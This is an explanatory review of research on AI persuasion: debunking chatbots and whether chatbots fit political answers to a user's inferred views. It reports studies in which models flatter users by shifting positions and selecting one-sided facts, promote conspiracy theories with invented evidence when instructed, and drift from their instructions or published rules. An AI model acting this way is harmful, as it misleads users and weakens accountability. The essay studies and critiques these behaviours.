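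Outside politics, *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared personalised AI dialogues with generic textbook passages about popular psychology myths, such as the idea that people have different "learning styles". The dialogues worked better immediately and after ten days, but by two months the two groups' results were similar. Answering a person's reasons may speed up a correction that a good text eventually achieves too. The original conspiracy experiments can't test this because no participants read such a text.

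Tailoring could even make a rebuttal less persuasive. Justin Dollman (2025) tried the public version of the debunking chatbot and found that it argued too much on the believer's terms. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, he recounts that it gave its most convincing point only when he asked for the single most damaging piece of evidence. A generic rebuttal could have opened with that point. One person's impression is weak evidence, but the trade-off is real, because the reasons people give aren't necessarily the weakest parts of their theory.

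A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could give some believers an LLM's rebuttal to their own reasons, and give others a rebuttal it wrote for someone who held the same theory for different reasons. The two rebuttals would have the same author, style and general quality, and would differ mainly in whose reasons they answered. Hackenburg and Margetts used a similar control when they showed people messages tailored to someone else's attributes. A third group could read the most effective rebuttal from an earlier round of testing. Comparing this group with the first would directly measure the gain from tailoring.

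### People who did not change their minds

The average effect can be large even if most people keep their theory. In the first experiment of the 2024 article, 27% of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. In *Just the Facts*, 1,058 people from the seven versions with evidence explained their reaction to the AI. Of these, 474 (45%) had ended at least as certain as they began. Some complained of bias or a lack of depth.

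In the 2024 experiments, the effect was 5.8 points (0.3 to 11.4), well below the average, among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world. People with little trust in AI also changed their beliefs less, though still substantially.

In *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a University of Maryland study, 15 people discussed election fraud with ChatGPT for three rounds, and ten discussed the best genre of music. The median change in belief was zero, and most participants kept their original views. The researchers interpret this as a sign that short factual rebuttals rarely shift beliefs rooted in mistrust or partisan identity, but 25 participants are too few to support such a broad conclusion. With groups this small, random variation could easily hide an average effect of 10 points. The median could also be zero even if a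 few people changed their minds enough to lower the average. The study's practical problems may be more informative. ChatGPT drifted from its instructions and made unsupported claims, so participants didn't all get the same treatment.

Changing a belief about one event may also not change related political attitudes. The dialogues about the Trump attempt didn't raise trust in the official explanation, perhaps because there was hardly any explanation yet. The dialogues about Kirk did raise it, but they didn't affect support for political violence, which was already very low. Evidence on later conspiracy theories is mixed. Two months after the first Trump experiment, people from the debunking group were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt on his life. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers found no such effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting.

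All these experiments depend on people being willing to have the conversation. Even among the survey participants whom Linegar and colleagues assigned to a chatbot, 31% sent fewer than three messages. The public debunking site attracted over 30,000 visitors within months, but most left without finishing a dialogue. According to Dollman, those who finished and shared their data were mostly Democrats and unusually well educated. Among this group, 61% became less certain of the theory they had entered, 23% didn't change and 17% became more certain. There was no control group, so these figures can't show how much of the change the chatbot caused, and some visitors had never believed the theory they entered.

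## What do these results imply for chatbots that fit political answers to the user?

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers told a model to persuade people of an assigned position. In everyday use, nobody assigns a chatbot a side when a user asks about voter ID laws, but it may have information about the user's politics from earlier conversations or infer them from the wording of the question. How the chatbot uses this information matters more than whether it has it.

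Suppose two Americans ask a chatbot whether voters should have to show photo ID. One is a conservative who thinks voter ID is a reasonable safeguard, and the other is a progressive who thinks talk of fraud is a pretext for keeping vulnerable people from voting. They resemble characters that Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) wrote for *AI Pandering*, a study of how chatbots treat users with different politics. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the research shows only that people very rarely impersonate other voters and that ID laws have had little effect on turnout.

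| What the chatbot does | Answer to the conservative | Answer to the progressive |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the same facts differently | Both findings, framed as whether the safeguard is worth its cost | Both findings, framed as whether the law keeps anyone from voting |
| Answers the user's objection | Both findings, and a reply to the worry that impersonation only looks rare because nobody checks | Both findings, and a reply to the worry that stable turnout hides losses among poorer voters |
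| Selects different facts | Only that ID laws have had little effect on turnout | Only that impersonation is very rare |
| Agrees | Voter ID is a sensible safeguard | Voter ID is a way to suppress votes |

A chatbot that changes its framing or replies to an objection still gives each user both findings. One that selects facts gives each user only the finding that suits their side, although every sentence is true. If the chatbot simply agrees, neither user learns anything. The debunking dialogues mostly answered objections, so we can infer little from their success about chatbots that select facts or agree with the user.

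### Do answers change with the user's politics?

Chatbots do fit their political answers to the user, but how much depends on the chatbot and the topic. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six AI systems in 7,500 scripted conversations. In most of them, the user revealed a randomly assigned political identity while chatting, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones, on a scale from 0 (should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Google's Gemma 4 never took a position. Claude Opus 4.8 took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users, but in only about 3% of its answers to everyone else.

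All six systems moved towards the user's taste when asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so Timoneda concludes that their restraint on abortion is a policy rather than an inability to tailor answers. On climate change, four systems gave almost identical answers to committed sceptics and people who accepted the science, but Grok 4.3 did not. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, its answers averaged 9.6 for users who had revealed nothing and 6.8 for strong sceptics. In about a quarter of its answers to sceptics, it called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Every system condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it.

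A chatbot that refuses to take sides can still have favoured the user's view earlier in the conversation. DeepSeek and Mistral refused about three-quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but their replies had already leaned towards the user's view while the user was still explaining it. The few answers from systems that mostly refused are also weak evidence of a general pattern. GPT-5.5 is the only system whose shift on abortion remains under the most pessimistic assumptions about how it would have answered the questions it refused.

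A single sentence about the user can change a model's political answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models 500 survey questions that divide the parties. Without an introduction, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70–77% of the questions. When the user was introduced as a conservative Republican, the answers moved sharply to the right and that share fell to 14–43%. When the user was introduced as a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85–93%.

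Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models treat an anonymous questioner as someone who wants a left-leaning answer. When they asked the models what the anonymous person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. Timoneda's results don't show the same one-sided pattern, since GPT-5.5 accommodated liberals more fully and Grok mainly accommodated conservatives. The methods may explain some of the difference, because Törnberg and Schimmel used party labels and multiple-choice questions, whereas Timoneda's users expressed opinions in conversation.

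A chatbot can fit its political answers to users who never mention their politics. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues compared pairs of questions that differed only in politically contested terms. The change in wording reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed models. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT also adapted its answers to political views it inferred from stored memories and custom instructions, even when the question was about something else.

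Such inferences can go wrong. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that two models gave more conservative answers to politicised factual questions when the user was Black than when the user was White. Most Black Americans vote Democratic, so the models can't simply have been matching the user's likely politics.

Bisbee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that chatbots change the information itself. They instructed another LLM to play users who try to win the chatbot over. ChatGPT and Grok recommended different news sources to users with different politics, expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts, and moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. Most people who ask a political question are less persistent than these simulated users, so the figures may overstate what happens in ordinary use.

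### What users could gain and lose

The strongest argument for tailored answers is that they could correct mistakes on both sides. The 2024 debunking dialogues reduced even belief in election fraud. Given a user's reasons for distrusting climate models or nuclear power, a chatbot could address those reasons first and choose a framing the user is less likely to dismiss as partisan. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Portraying ChatGPT as politically biased made its corrections less persuasive.

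There is also some evidence that flattery does less damage than people expect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger and choosing how far to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they leaned, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, the conversations brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the reverse.

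They attribute this to the chatbot still raising enough points people had overlooked to outweigh its bias. When they made it more sycophantic, the moderating effect shrank, and choices were no longer significantly closer together than without a chatbot. Most of the tasks weren't political, though, and people had real incentives to choose well. Someone who invests badly loses money, whereas a mistaken belief about immigration usually has no consequences for the person who holds it. People may therefore be less willing to let an unwelcome fact change their minds about politics.

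The case for harm rests on evidence that chatbots can harden political views by reinforcing them. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, and validation made the conversations enjoyable. This suggests that a chatbot that stopped complimenting its users could still harden their views by giving them one-sided facts.

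Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, so people may not notice the sycophancy. But Rathje and colleagues had deliberately made these chatbots agreeable, and according to Conlon and Schwardmann, the same experiments found no effect from standard models. Both studies suggest that more sycophancy makes people hold on to their views more firmly, but neither shows that today's ordinary chatbots polarise their users on average.

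It is less clear whether companies have a reason to make chatbots more sycophantic. Rathje's participants preferred agreement to challenge, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results could hold if people like agreement only up to a point. Commercial pressure may also discourage sycophancy. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports the Financial Times data editor's argument that chatbots push people towards mainstream and expert opinion because customers usually want accurate information.

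Even if nobody's opinion changes, private answers make it hard to hold anyone to account. Rival parties and journalists can criticise an advertisement that everyone sees. If a chatbot tells the conservative only about turnout and the progressive only about impersonation, neither can see from their own conversation that anything is missing. Someone would have to compare the two answers to find out, as Timoneda did with scripted users. Such comparisons also go out of date. Grok 3 shifted its answers on abortion towards both liberals and conservatives, but Grok 4.3, tested five months later, shifted only towards conservatives.

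### "Tailoring adds little, so it is harmless"

The large British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues supports the first half of this inference, because tailoring added 0.43 points, only about 5% of the 8.34-point effect of a basic instruction to persuade. Those points measure movement on a scale of support for a policy, not a share of votes. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on that scale still opposes the policy, and even someone who changes sides on it may still vote for the same party.

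Tailored answers can still be harmful even if tailoring adds little persuasive power. The experiment measured how far models moved people towards a position the researchers had assigned. A chatbot that reinforces users' existing views moves people in different directions, and those shifts can cancel out completely in an average. Suppose support for voter ID is 70 among conservatives and 30 among progressives, and a sycophantic chatbot moves them to 75 and 25. If the groups are the same size, average support stays at 50, but the gap between them grows from 40 points to 50.

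Opinion scales can also miss differences in what users learn. The two users in the voter ID example might read their one-sided answers without changing their opinions. Researchers would have to ask what each user now knew about fraud and turnout to detect the difference.

### "Tailored dialogues corrected beliefs, so tailored answers help"

In the debunking experiments, researchers set the goal of correcting a false belief, and the model answered each person's reasons for holding it. A chatbot that adjusts its answers to a user's party does not have that goal and may not have information about the user's reasons. The dialogues' success shows that answering people's reasons can reduce false beliefs when someone directs the model to do so.

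In four experiments in 2026, Costello and colleagues had 3,996 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. In the second experiment, standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it. The difference in size was not statistically significant. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories false, so arguing for the truth gave the model little or no advantage in changing average belief.

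People in the first two experiments also rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative and collaborative, and its arguments as stronger. (A pooled analysis in the same paper reports higher overall ratings for the debunking model, which is hard to reconcile with its abstract.) User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a political answer is accurate.

An instruction to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief considerably, to 4.6 points, and left the fall at 11.0. The rise shrank partly because GPT-4o made no real attempt to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

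When GPT-4o did promote the theory under this instruction, it still had 64% of its usual effect. It could emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them. The voter ID example carries the same risk, since a rule against false claims wouldn't prevent a chatbot from giving each user a true but incomplete answer.

The fourth experiment compared newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but these experiments don't show whether the same model would resist telling partisan users what they want to hear.

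### Warnings, memory and developers' rules

An obvious remedy, telling people when a message has been fitted to them, did not remove the advantage of targeted political ads in three studies by Carrella and colleagues (of 666, 432 and 669 people). A pop-up warned readers that an ad seemed written to appeal to their personality. In the first study, targeted ads scored 2.68 out of 5 for persuasiveness without the warning and 2.66 with it, compared with 2.47 for ads that didn't match the reader.

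Carrella and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they call the effect of the warnings practically zero. They counted any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, but that is more than half of the targeting advantage in each study. In the third study, the warning seems to have removed about a third of the advantage. The studies also measured how persuasive people found the ads, not whether the ads changed their minds. A warning about a chatbot could work differently, and it could have a drawback. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, doubts about ChatGPT's neutrality weakened the effect of accurate corrections.

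Chatbots with memory can also adapt to a user over days or months, which a single conversation can't capture. In *Tailored to you*, a study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot every day for five days. The chatbot either remembered earlier sessions, had a summary of the person's answers to a long survey, or had no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days passed, but personalisation made no clear difference to either. After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice.

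These conversations were about relationships, so they can't show how personalisation affects political views. But in an exploratory analysis, the number of personal details people revealed grew faster when the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. If the same happens in political conversations, a chatbot with memory would learn more and more about a user's views without having to ask.

Developers' published rules largely leave open whether chatbots may fit political answers to the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, says they should not have an agenda, and Anthropic publishes scores for how even-handedly its models treat opposing political positions. According to Timoneda, who checked both companies' documents in July 2026, neither states how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. The companies' published tests vary the slant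 of the request but not the user's identity, and each consists of a single exchange, so they could miss differences that emerge over a longer conversation. Models also don't always follow the written rules. In OpenAI's own tests of the whole *Model Spec*, compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Sarah Cen, who co-wrote a large study of chatbots' answers about elections, told Fortune (2025) that it could be better to start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation develop from there. In the voter ID example, both users would first read the same two findings. The conservative could then ask whether impersonation only looks rare, and the progressive could ask whether average turnout hides losses among poorer voters. The chatbot would answer each person's question without guessing what a conservative or a progressive would like to hear.
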